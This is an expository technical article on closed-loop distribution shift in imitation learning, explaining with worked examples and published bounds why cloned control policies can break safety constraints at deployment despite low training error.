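# Closed-loop distribution shift and constraint violations at deployment

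## How a policy's own actions change the states it meets

Closed-loop distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in the data engineers used to train or check an automatic controller and the situations the controller meets once it runs. The controller's own actions produce the mismatch. It can arise wherever one decision affects the situation for the next, as in driving, robot manipulation or insulin dosing. The main consequence for safety is that a limit that held throughout training, and in every test on recorded data, can fail after deployment even though nothing in the outside world has changed. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) traces the first report of the effect to Pomerleau's 1989 work on a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle.

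### States, policies and constraints

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For a car, it might include the position, the speed and the traffic nearby. An *action* is what the controller does in that state, and the *policy*, usually written π, is the rule that picks the action. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Running a policy for a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon* T, produces a *trajectory*, which is an alternating sequence of states and actions.

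Many policies are first trained to copy an *expert*. The expert performs the task while a recorder stores each state and the action the expert took there. The expert can be a person with a joystick, a scripted controller or an already trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). *Behaviour cloning* then treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output.

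How often each state occurs depends on which policy is in control, even in the same environment. The *state-visitation distribution* of a policy π, written d_π, describes these frequencies. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines it as the probability of each state at step t, given that π made all the earlier decisions, averaged over the T steps. The dynamics are usually unknown and complicated, so we can't calculate d_π directly and have to estimate it by running π and recording the states it visits.

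The *support* of a dataset is the set of states and actions that occur in it with more than negligible frequency. In a state outside the support, a learned policy still outputs an action, but no recorded example constrains which one.

Safety limits enter as a second signal beside the reward for doing the task. In the standard formulation, which Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply to diabetes treatment, a *constraint cost* counts or measures violations along the trajectory and a *budget* caps the expected total. Their version gives later steps less weight. Without that discounting, and for a cost c that depends only on the state, the requirement is

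T × (average of c over d_π) ≤ budget.

The average covers the states this policy reaches. The average of the same c over an expert's recordings, or over logs from last month's version of the policy, can be zero even when the average over this policy's own states is large.

The terms *closed loop* and *open loop* come from control engineering. A textbook on feedback hosted by Caltech defines a closed loop as systems that influence each other in a cycle, and an open loop as the result of breaking that cycle. An engineer who feeds a policy recorded states one at a time and compares its outputs with the expert's is running it in open loop, because a bad output has no effect on the next recorded state. When the same policy drives the car, it runs in closed loop, and each output helps determine the next input.

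A policy's actions can affect its later inputs through the world, since braking changes where the car is a moment later. They can also do so directly, when the policy receives its own previous action as an input. Spencer and colleagues illustrate the direct route with a car that learns to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, the driver's previous action almost always predicts the current one, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. A cloned policy learns to repeat the previous action, which makes it look accurate on the recordings. But when it brakes once by mistake while driving, it receives "brake" as an input and brakes again.

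### Shift from outside and shift from the policy

Many deployment failures come from *external* shift, in which the world or the sensors change regardless of what the policy does. For example, snow falls, a camera is replaced, or a hospital's patients grow older. Such shifts can be severe. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed published benchmark results and found that one training method, DrQ-v2, lost about 58% of its score in a driving simulator under mild changes of weather and lighting, and about 96% under the hardest ones. When the benchmark swapped one robot arm for two other models, all seven methods lost roughly 75% to 84% of their score.

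A policy can also violate safety constraints that it met in training. Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms designed to satisfy a constraint, each on a single simulated patient per age group and type of diabetes, and then tested them on nine other patients. The requirements were a risk index below 5 and blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average on the training patients, but none met either requirement on the new patients, whose bodies responded differently to the same dose.

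*Policy-caused* shift can occur even when the dynamics, sensors and starting conditions are exactly as they were in training, because the policy takes the system into states the expert did not reach. This is closed-loop distribution shift in the strict sense. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) calls it "endogenous" shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes an algorithm that changes the distribution of its own inputs, using the example of content recommendation, where the items shown change what users like or drive some of them away.

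Only policy-caused shift depends on what the policy learned. A team worried about snow can collect snowy footage before training, and the footage stays relevant when they retrain. But they can't collect the states a policy will reach through its own mistakes until they have trained it. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem. The usual statistical corrections for a changed input distribution need samples from the new distribution, and here that distribution is "*directly* an effect of decisions made earlier by the policy". Retraining to fix the shift produces a new policy, with a new d_π and possibly new gaps.

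Policy-caused shift is harder to separate from outside change when other people or machines react to the policy. Binny and Dixit consider a robot that plans its path around other moving agents by predicting where they will go. Once its designers add a safety margin for prediction error, the robot moves differently, the other agents respond, and the old error measurements no longer describe the new encounters. The other agents' behavior changes, but the robot's own controller causes the change, so it counts as policy-caused shift. It is also more complicated than *covariate shift*, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the correct output for each input stays the same. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes a similar distinction for medicine. A triage system that changes which patients arrive, but not what their symptoms mean, causes covariate shift, whereas other deployed models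 change the relation between features and outcomes.

Wibowo and colleagues reserve "distributional shift" for cases where some mechanism that generates the data has changed, such as the dynamics, the sensors or the way hardware executes the policy. They treat the gap between a dataset and the states a newly learned policy visits as a consequence of learning, not a shift. Their definition is useful because anyone who claims "robustness to distribution shift" must then say which mechanism they varied. But constraint violations still matter when no mechanism has changed, and the broader usage is the common one in the imitation-learning literature.

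### A worked example: the drifting offset

Suppose a machine has to stay close to a line. The state is its offset x from the line, the action is a push u, and the dynamics are

x′ = 1.1x + u,

where x′ is the offset one step later. Left alone, an offset grows by 10% a step. The constraint is that |x| stays below 1; each step that breaks it costs 1, and the budget is zero.

The expert plays u = −0.6x, which makes the dynamics x′ = 0.5x, so the offset halves at every step. The demonstrations start with |x| ≤ 0.2 and the offset shrinks from there, so the data contain no states outside that range.

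Within the range of its training data, the learner copies the expert except for a small constant bias b, outputting u = −0.6x + b. Outside that range, it outputs 0. Both versions of the learner below start at x = 0, on the line.

| Step | Offset with b = 0.09 | Offset with b = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| 3 | 0.158 | 0.210 (outside the data) |
| 4 | 0.169 | 0.231 |
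| 10 | 0.180 | 0.409 |
| 19 | 0.180 | 0.965 |
| 20 | 0.180 | 1.061 (constraint broken) |

Within the range of the data, the learner's offset follows x′ = 0.5x + b, which settles at x = 2b. With b = 0.09, the offset settles at 0.18, which is inside that range, and stays there indefinitely without violating the constraint. With b = 0.12, it would settle at 0.24, but that is outside the range. At step 3 the offset reaches 0.21, past the edge of the data, where the learned rule no longer corrects it. The offset then grows by 10% a step and violates the constraint 17 steps later.

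The critical value is b = 0.10, but the training error doesn't reveal it. The learner's error on the recorded states is b, so the two versions score 0.09 and 0.12. The critical value depends on how strongly the expert's rule pulls the offset back and how widely the demonstrations spread, and an average of one-step errors includes neither. The dataset contains no other warning. Its largest offset is a fifth of the limit, and the constraint cost over all its states is zero regardless of the learner.

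Equal errors can even lead to opposite outcomes. Take a third learner whose error is also 0.12 in size at every recorded state, but always pushes it back across the line, with −0.12 when x is positive and +0.12 otherwise. Its offset goes 0, 0.12, −0.06, 0.09, −0.075 and eventually alternates between about 0.08 and −0.08, never coming near the edge of the data. Any score based on the size of the errors would rate this learner the same as the one that fails.

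The learner's behaviour outside the data matters as much as its bias. If the learner with b = 0.12 had extended its rule past 0.2 instead of outputting no correction, it would have come to rest at 0.24, which is outside the data but still far below the limit. The demonstrations contain no offsets above 0.2, so they cannot determine which of these the learner will do, and leaving the data may or may not lead to an accident.

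Distribution shift alone is less alarming than that. Even the harmless learner spends nearly all its time around 0.18, whereas the expert passes through such offsets briefly and spends most of its time near zero. The learner's state-visitation distribution has shifted, but only to states that also appear in the expert's recordings. Spencer and colleagues express the difference as the ratio of a state's frequency under the learner to its frequency under the expert. If this ratio is finite everywhere, the recordings hold at least some information about how to recover, but they cannot help if the learner reaches states with no recordings, where the ratio is infinite.

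The length of a trial run also affects whether it reveals a failure. The failing learner would have passed a trial that stopped at step 19, even though it had already spent most of that time in states outside its training data.

The biases here are large (the expert's own pushes never exceed 0.12 within the data) and constant, whereas real errors vary. Still, something similar happens with real systems. Jia (2026), in *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse*, compressed a 12-layer robot policy into an 8-layer copy. On recorded data, the copy reached 0.996 of the original's accuracy at predicting the gripper and matched it on the direction of movement. But when both ran in closed loop on a simulated task, putting an aubergine into a basket, the original succeeded in 40 of 72 trials and the copy in none. In the 24 trials examined more closely, the original moved the object 20 times and grasped it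 20 times. The copy moved it 18 times and grasped it 11 times, but never got it to the basket.

This case also involves an external shift, since both policies had learned from a large collection of robot recordings made elsewhere. That shift cannot by itself explain the difference between them, because the original worked in the same simulator. Training the copy on the original's own runs in that simulator eventually repaired it. This suggests that the recordings lacked something necessary for the copy to work, though the repair alone does not show whether the gap was in the states or in the look of the scene.

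### Where the shift enters

Imitation learning shows this most directly, as in the offset example. The policy is trained to minimise error on the states the expert visits, but at deployment it acts in the states its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues point out that this breaks the assumption behind most statistical learning that training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that in the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the horizon.

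The shift can also come from a learned model of the dynamics. Engineers often fit such a model to data collected under an earlier policy, then let a new policy plan or practise inside it. If the data only cover offsets of up to 0.2, they don't show how the machine behaves at 0.5, but the model will still produce predictions there, and the new policy may come to rely on them. Wibowo and colleagues discuss a formula that divides the probability of a trajectory under the training conditions by its probability in the real environment, then splits this ratio into two factors at each step. One factor compares the model's prediction of the next state with the true dynamics. The other compares how likely each of the two policies is to take the action. In practice the factors are not independent, because the new policy's actions determine which of the model's errors affect the result.

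Finally, the evidence for a policy's safety can be out of date even when the policy is sound. This applies to formal guarantees as well as tests on recorded states. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that detects obstacles with a camera-based system and plans a path around them. Its engineers drive it around, measure how far the detected outlines fall short of the real obstacles, and enlarge the outlines until the error rate is acceptable. With larger outlines, the planner chooses other paths, so the robot sees the obstacles from positions that were not in the measurements, and the guarantee no longer applies. The same problem arises in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), where the controller changes from one episode to the next. Carrying an error threshold calibrated under one policy over to the next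 requires an extra allowance for how far the two policies' trajectories can differ.

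## Why small imitation errors grow with the length of a task

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University from camera images of the road. The first version learned from 1,200 simulated road images. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau foresaw that if the network learned from a human driver instead, examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also have to learn how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

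The next version did learn from a human driver. It took in a 30-by-32-pixel image, passed it through five intermediate units and chose among 30 steering directions. A good driver stays near the centre of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back from near the edge. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau expected the network to stray from the centre occasionally and to need those examples. He considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose, but that would have been dangerous in traffic. Someone would also have had to switch the learning off during each swerve away from the centre. Instead, he used software to shift each camera image sideways, making 14 extra views as if the van stood elsewhere on the road, and adjusted the steering direction to match.

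Pomerleau (1992), in *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, compared three networks on a 100-metre stretch of bicycle path. The first, trained only on unaltered images, soon drove off the right side. The second was also trained on shifted and rotated images, and it completed the stretch, on average 29 cm right of centre. The third also kept a varied store of earlier images to learn from, and averaged 3 cm. Pomerleau blamed the first network's crash on a training drive that ended in a long right turn, which had taught the network to favour turning right, though the crash is often read as a pure case of missing recovery data. However, a bias to the right would matter much less if the network could steer back from the edge.

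*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple linear rule that drove a car in a racing video game by predicting a player's steering from the screen image. The car failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of additional training data fixed this. Neither underfitting nor overfitting explains the failures, because the rule was flexible enough for the task and its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error.

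### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much more total cost a learner can incur than the expert over a task of T steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability e at each step when tested on states the expert visits.

Until its first error, the learner has taken the same actions as the expert, so it has visited the states the expert would have visited. Its chance of making that first error at any particular step is therefore at most e. These chances add up over the steps, so the probability that the learner has erred by step t is at most e × t.

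Before the first error, the learner costs exactly what the expert would. After it, we know nothing about the learner's actions, because e describes only the expert's states. So we assume the worst, an extra cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most e × t, and over the whole task it is at most

e × (1 + 2 + … + T) = e × T(T + 1)/2.

If e = 0.001 and T = 100, and every step from the first error onward counts as a violation, the bound is 0.001 × 5,050, or about 5 expected violations. The learner would make only 0.1 errors on average over 100 of the expert's states.

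Ross and colleagues state the result as e × T² instead, which is about twice as large. The larger figure covers errors that are unevenly spread across steps. If e is only an average over the 100 steps, all of the error could be in the first step, where the learner would then make a mistake with probability 0.1. That mistake could lead to violations at up to 100 steps, so the expected number of violations is up to 10.

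Expected violations can grow quadratically with task length even in a very simple environment. Suppose an expert walks along a ledge by always choosing "straight". Any other action leads to a fall, nobody can climb back, and each step spent at the bottom is a violation. A learner that chooses wrongly with probability 0.001 at each step on the ledge can expect 4.9 violations in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so doubling the task length nearly quadruples the expected violations. The growth can't stay quadratic, because a task of T steps has at most T violations. Once T approaches the inverse of the error probability (here 1,000 steps), the learner will probably fall during the task.

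Mistakes can build up even when the learner is able to recover. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor learns to continue a sequence from the correct previous output, but at test time has to use its own previous output. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes follows if each error makes the later outputs wrong until another error makes them right again. For e = 0.001 and T = 100, it gives 4.7 mistakes, almost the same as in the ledge example, because a second error rarely happens in time to undo the first.

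In many tasks, errors grow more slowly than this. Bagnell suggests treating T as an effective horizon, which is how long one mistake can affect what follows, rather than as the number of decisions in the task. A car that always returns to its lane within ten steps has an effective horizon of about ten, even on a drive of ten thousand steps. But whether the car returns depends on what the learner does off-centre, and the expert's recordings may not show what to do there. One way to fill this gap is to train the learner on the states it reaches itself, which is the idea behind the DAgger algorithm.

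If the expert never violates the constraint and the safety budget allows one expected violation per task, the bound requires an error rate below about 0.0002 for a 100-step task. For a 1,000-step task, which is ten times longer, the rate must be a hundred times lower, about 0.000002.

### A guarantee that does not worsen with the horizon

For more than a decade, many researchers took the quadratic bound to mean that behaviour cloning is inherently bad at long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is too pessimistic. Their learner assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in state s, and training picks the policy that minimises the *logarithmic loss*

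sum of log(1/π(a | s)), over every step of every demonstration.

The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the expert's actions. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so minimising the loss means choosing the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most likely.

The analysis compares the learner and the expert over whole trajectories. Let P(τ) be the probability that the learner produces trajectory τ, and Q(τ) the probability that the expert does. The *squared Hellinger distance* between them is

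D² = sum over all τ of (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))².

It is 0 if the two behave identically and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. (With continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum.) Suppose training chooses from a finite set of N candidate policies, using n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n.

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues also prove that the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most 4R × D², where total reward over the task lies between 0 and R. Their combined guarantee is

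shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ)/n.

The bound does not include the task length T, so with a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 0.014R whether the task lasts a hundred steps or a million.

This requires the expert's own policy to be one of the candidates, a condition called *realizability*. R and log N must also stay fixed as the task gets longer. A fixed log N is reasonable when one network with the same weights handles every step, but log N grows in proportion to T if each step has its own separately learned rule. Finally, the expert must be deterministic. For an expert that sometimes acts at random, the shortfall generally shrinks like 1/√n rather than 1/n, so each further gain in accuracy takes many more demonstrations.

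Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game BeamRider. As the horizon grew, the imitator's shortfall barely changed in the walking task and shrank slightly in BeamRider. It grew with length when a language model had to close nested brackets correctly, which they attribute to longer strings needing a more complex policy. I wouldn't rely too heavily on the two good results for safety purposes. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so realizability held by design, and the experimenters rescaled rewards so that the expert's average total was 1 at every horizon.

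### Why the two results are compatible

Both arguments use the probability p that the learner disagrees with the expert *anywhere* in a task. If the two never disagree, they collect the same reward, and if they do, the learner loses at most R. The learner's average shortfall is therefore at most R × p. The value of p is the same whether we measure it on the expert's trajectories or the learner's, because these coincide until the first disagreement, so distribution shift adds no further penalty to a bound stated in terms of p.

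The classical argument starts from the per-step error e and can only show that p is at most e × T, which gives one factor of T. The other factor comes from the total cost, which can reach T when every step may cost 1. Foster and colleagues remove the first factor by bounding p directly from the number of complete demonstrations.

The ledge example shows how longer demonstrations help. A policy that errs with probability 0.001 at each step assigns a 100-step demonstration a probability of 0.999 to the power 100, or about 0.905. Its chance of reproducing ten such demonstrations is still 0.37, so ten are only weak evidence against it. With a thousand demonstrations the chance is below 10⁻⁴³, whereas the expert's own policy reproduces them all with certainty. Minimizing logarithmic loss will then select the expert's policy if it is available. In general, with n demonstrations of T steps, a policy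 on the ledge can fit the data nearly as well as the expert's only if its error rate per step, e, is around 1/(nT) or less. The tolerable e therefore shrinks as T grows, while p, the probability of an error somewhere in the task, stays near 1/n.

Errors may also cluster, in which case longer demonstrations don't expose them. Suppose a driving policy is wrong only in fog, where it errs at every step, fog lasts for an entire drive, and one drive in a thousand is foggy. The per-step error is 0.001 for any length of drive. The probability p of at least one error in a drive is also 0.001, because all the errors fall in the foggy drives. If errors occurred independently at the same rate, p would be almost 0.1 for a 100-step drive.

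The quadratic bound applies when we know only a learner's e, and the newer guarantee applies when the learner has fitted enough whole demonstrations under the stated conditions. An engineer who measures a per-step error of 0.001 on held-out recordings, but doesn't know how the errors are distributed, still has only the quadratic bound.

The choice of loss function matters less than it may seem. Foster and colleagues show that counting disagreements also gives a horizon-free guarantee if every candidate policy is deterministic and the chosen one matches every recorded action. But if training leaves a small error rate per step, the shortfall can again be as large as R × T times that rate. Logarithmic loss handles imperfect training better, but the slack it allows is for a whole demonstration, so a fixed slack at every step would still add up over a longer task.

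### When the bounded quantity is a count of violations

The guarantee is independent of T only if R stays fixed, but for many safety constraints R grows with T. If the constraint cost is 1 for each violating step, the total can be as high as T, so R = T. The guarantee then limits the learner's violations beyond the expert's to 8T × log(2N/δ)/n. In the earlier example, that limit is 1.4 over 100 steps and 14 over 1,000.

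By contrast, when the limit is on the chance that a task contains any violation, the bound stays at 0.014 for both lengths, because that chance never exceeds 1. The table gives the growth for a deterministic expert and a fixed number of demonstrations, following Foster and colleagues.

| What the limit applies to | One policy shared across steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any violation (R = 1) | No growth | Grows with T |
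| Number of violating steps (R = T) | Grows with T | Grows with T² |

These two kinds of limit are easy to confuse in practice. A robot arm that bumps a table once and one that leans on it for the remaining 900 steps count the same under the first kind but very differently under the second. If the limit is a fixed number of violating steps, the number of demonstrations has to grow in proportion to the length of the task, even in the favourable column. For an expert that acts partly at random, as people do, it may have to grow with the square of that length.

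Better algorithms can't remove the linear growth in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which the expected shortfall of any imitation algorithm is at least proportional to T/n, even if the algorithm can consult the expert during training. In some settings, knowing the dynamics slows growth that would otherwise be quadratic. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) proves a rate of T to the power 1.5 for a deterministic expert and a finite set of states. At T = 100, this gives a factor of 1,000, compared with 10,000 for quadratic growth.

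### When the learner cannot match the expert

I expect realizability to be the condition that fails most often. Bagnell calls it generally far too strict. The expert may see things the learner's sensors miss, or the learner may be too small to match the expert, as could be true of Jia's compressed robot policy.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which some candidate policy is within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² of the expert, but training with logarithmic loss returns one whose squared distance is of order ε² × T, up to a constant ceiling. More data doesn't help, because the method converges to the wrong candidate. Switching to another loss that adds up errors step by step doesn't help either, since every such method can increase the squared distance by a factor of order T. A different statistical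 procedure avoids this increase in principle, but it is computationally impractical. This may explain the failures in the racing game, where the linear rule fitted the steering well but not perfectly and extra recordings never stopped them.

Continuous actions undermine a more basic assumption. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that both guarantees require the learner to usually choose exactly the same action as the expert, or to produce nearly the same probability distribution over actions. A learner can do this when the choice is "left" or "right". But if a deterministic expert turns the wheel by 3.7 degrees, a learner that turns it by 3.7001 degrees has made an error by this standard. A learner that spreads its probability smoothly over nearby angles does no better, because it gives the exact angle a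 probability of zero, which makes its Hellinger distance from the expert as large as possible.

The machine with the drifting offset has the same problem. Both biased learners, with b = 0.09 and b = 0.12, differ from the expert at every recorded state, so e = 1 for both and the quadratic bound exceeds the number of steps in the task. The bound is therefore the same for the learner that settles safely and the one that breaks the constraint. Foster and colleagues' walking task also had continuous actions, and cloning worked well there, so a policy can still succeed without the guarantee. But we then have to measure *how far* the learner's action is from the expert's and work out how the dynamics change that difference, which in some systems grows exponentially with the horizon.

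## When errors grow exponentially in continuous control

In the machine with the drifting offset, uncorrected offsets grow by 10% a step, so a deviation of 0.001 reaches about 0.12 after 50 steps and passes the limit of 1 after 73. Making the starting deviation ten times smaller through more accurate training delays the violation by only 24 steps. Between 50 and 100 steps, the deviation grows by another factor of 117, while the quadratic bound for discrete actions only quadruples.

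Whether a small error grows exponentially depends on the dynamics and on how the policy reacts to the deviation. Control theory has a precise condition that rules out such growth.

### Exponential incremental stability

Run the same system twice, once with states x and actions u, and once with states z and actions w. The system is *exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable* if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every such pair of runs,

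|x(t+1) − z(t+1)| ≤ C ρ^t |x(1) − z(1)| + C × sum over k = 1, …, t of ρ^(t−k) |u(k) − w(k)|.

The first term is the effect of starting in different states, and the second adds up the effects of all the differences in action so far. Each effect eventually shrinks by a factor of ρ per step, though it can grow at first if C is above 1. If the runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than ε, their states never differ by more than Cε/(1 − ρ), however long the runs last.

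A system is *open-loop stable* if this condition holds when both action sequences are fixed in advance. It is *closed-loop stable* under a policy if the condition holds when that policy is in control and u and w are added to its actions. The drifting-offset machine is not open-loop stable, but under its expert it follows x′ = 0.5x. It is therefore closed-loop stable with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and a constant error of b can move it by at most 2b.

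Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the *learner's* policy is closed-loop stable, its execution error (the extra cost it incurs when it runs) is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's states, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. But the demonstrations come from the expert's closed loop and may not be enough to determine whether the learner's is also stable.

### Stable dynamics and a smooth expert are not enough

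The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues concerns problems that look easy. The dynamics are stable both in open loop and under the expert, and the expert is smooth and deterministic. With n demonstrations, a learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to some small ε. Yet for any algorithm that returns a "simple" policy, at least one problem in the family makes the expected execution error at least

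constant × 1.05^T × ε,

up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy can vary. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for a 100-step task and 17,000 for a 200-step one.

A policy is simple in this sense if its action depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with the state, and any randomness is the same in every state. An ordinary neural network trained to minimise squared error is simple, with or without a fixed amount of random noise added to its actions. The theorem restricts the policy, not the training method, so switching to another method doesn't help. Reinforcement learning on the same recordings also fails, even when the algorithm knows the cost function, unless it can interact further with the environment.

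The result matters for constraints because the expert's cost in these problems is always zero. A learner trained only on zero-cost demonstrations can therefore still reach the exponentially enlarged cost, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the amount of data grows.

Simchowitz and colleagues also built such a system and trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations. As training went on, the cloned policy's error on held-out recordings fell while its closed-loop performance worsened. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but over runs of up to 32 steps they did better than every learned policy, because the system settles by itself when the actions don't depend on its state.

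### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof uses two systems that produce the same recordings but need incompatible controllers. In a version with round numbers, the state has two coordinates, x and y, and the controller pushes them by u and v.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Expert's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
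| Expert's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Both systems are stable without control. In one step, each system's expert drives x to zero and shrinks y to a fifth of its value. Suppose every demonstration starts with x = 0. Each expert then applies u = −0.6y and v = 0, x stays at zero and y shrinks, so the recordings from the two systems are identical.

Near zero, a smooth learner that matches these recordings must choose u = ax − 0.6y, but the recordings don't determine a. Each step multiplies x by 1.4 + a in system A and by a − 0.9 in system B. To keep x from growing, a must be between −2.4 and −0.4 in A and between −0.1 and 1.9 in B, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, makes x grow by 15% a step in either system. A learner that copies A's expert perfectly but runs in B multiplies x by −2.3 every step.

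Imitation can destabilise a system that is stable on its own. In system A, a positive x drives y negative, and the 0.6y term then pulls x back. The expert's −0.6y cancels that pull, which is harmless because the expert also removes x directly. The learner copies the cancellation, but its data contain nothing about the direct correction that replaces the pull. If the learner left out the −0.6y, the system would stay stable, but the learner's actions would clearly differ from the expert's on the recorded states.

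To move x away from zero, the full construction starts half of the runs in a separate region where the correct action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate. The learner's error there leaves x slightly off zero at the next step. The expert makes no such error, so no demonstration shows how to correct it.

An engineer who knew the dynamics could avoid exponential error growth by considering only policies that stabilise them. Policies that are not simple can also avoid it, at least in this construction. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a system of the form x′ = ±1.1x + u, where the sign is unknown and 1.1 is an example value. Under one of the two signs, any smooth deterministic rule lets small offsets grow by at least 10% a step. But a controller that alternates between u = −1.1x and u = 1.1x removes the offset within two steps whichever sign is right.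 Choosing between them by coin flip also works well, because each flip either removes the offset or multiplies its size by 2.2. An offset of 0.001 therefore exceeds 1 only after nine bad flips in a row, a 1 in 512 chance.

This may be one reason *diffusion policies* succeed. They generate an action by gradually refining random noise, so the randomness in their actions can differ from state to state. In the experiment above, they accumulated less error than plain cloning.

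### When the dynamics are unstable

If the dynamics are unstable without control, no type of policy avoids exponential error growth in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for *any* method that learns from expert demonstrations alone, there are problems where the expected execution error is at least a constant times 2^T × ε, up to a ceiling. This holds even if the policy is random, changes abruptly or remembers its whole history, and even though the expert stabilises the system. Below the ceiling, the bound grows about a thousandfold every ten steps.

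The construction needs many state coordinates, about 43 for a 100-step task, and tricks such as alternating the sign can still work in one dimension. It also describes only the worst case. The drifting-offset machine is unstable without control, yet the learner with b = 0.09 stays safe indefinitely.

No algorithm can fix this in general, so the data have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning is enough if the demonstrated states are spread widely and smoothly around the expert's path. The ratio of execution error to training error then grows only linearly with the horizon, even when the dynamics are unstable. In the two-system example, a few demonstrations with x slightly away from zero would show which correction the learner needs.

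### Action chunking

Many robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially when the dynamics are open-loop stable. Control engineers usually distrust action chunking because the robot can't correct for disturbances between observations.

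During a chunk, the policy cannot react to a deviation and so cannot amplify it, while the stable dynamics shrink it. The policy reacts again only at the start of the next chunk. Suppose one such reaction can enlarge a deviation tenfold and the dynamics shrink it by 20% a step. With a chunk of 11 actions, the deviation still shrinks overall, because 10 × 0.8^11 is about 0.86. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification, so 21 actions are enough even if a reaction can enlarge the deviation a hundredfold.

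Zhang and colleagues measure a run's error by summing the squared differences between the learner's and the expert's states and actions, capping each step's contribution at 1. For long enough chunks, this total is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, whatever the horizon. If the expert always keeps a distance m (below 1) from the constraint, each violating step adds at least m² to the total, so the expected number of violating steps is at most the expected total divided by m². With m = 0.1, an expected total of 0.001 means at most 0.1 violating steps per task on average.

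The guarantee also requires that the chunked policy would stabilise some imagined version of the dynamics, which need not be accurate. Zhang and colleagues did not enforce this in their experiments and just trained networks to output several actions. On the hard but stable system of Simchowitz and colleagues, they used 100 demonstrations of 64 steps, and policies with chunks of 1 to 16 actions all reached a training error of at most 10⁻⁶. Errors still grew exponentially under the policy that observed the state at every step, and chunking curbed this growth.

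They also tested a simulated arm that has to hang up a tool. The demonstrations came from a deterministic, fully observed policy, so the quirks of human demonstrators can't explain the results. Success rose sharply when the arm carried out a few more actions per observation, but fell again when these chunks of actions became too long. At 20 actions a second, a chunk of 32 leaves the arm without feedback for 1.6 seconds. Predicting a long sequence but replanning after every action did not give the same benefit.

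A fast low-level controller tracked the arm's position commands, making the system approximately open-loop stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking ruined performance. The drifting-offset machine would have the same problem, because any error at the start of a chunk grows by 10% a step until the next observation.

Even robot arms may not meet the stability condition everywhere. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added a small error to one action at many points in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, then measured whether the resulting deviation grew. For most states the result was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, growth was more common than shrinkage. In human demonstrations, the median growth rate was 0.009 per step for picking up a can and 0.017 for fitting a square nut. At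 those rates, a deviation grows by about 24% and 50%, respectively, over the 24 steps measured. Letting the policy replan at every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage.

These measurements don't refute the theory, because a stable system can amplify a deviation before shrinking it. In System A above, with no control, an offset in x grows by about two thirds before it fades. Goyal also found that most of the growth came early in the window. But a designer who relies on chunking for safety can't assume that errors will have faded by the end of a short chunk.

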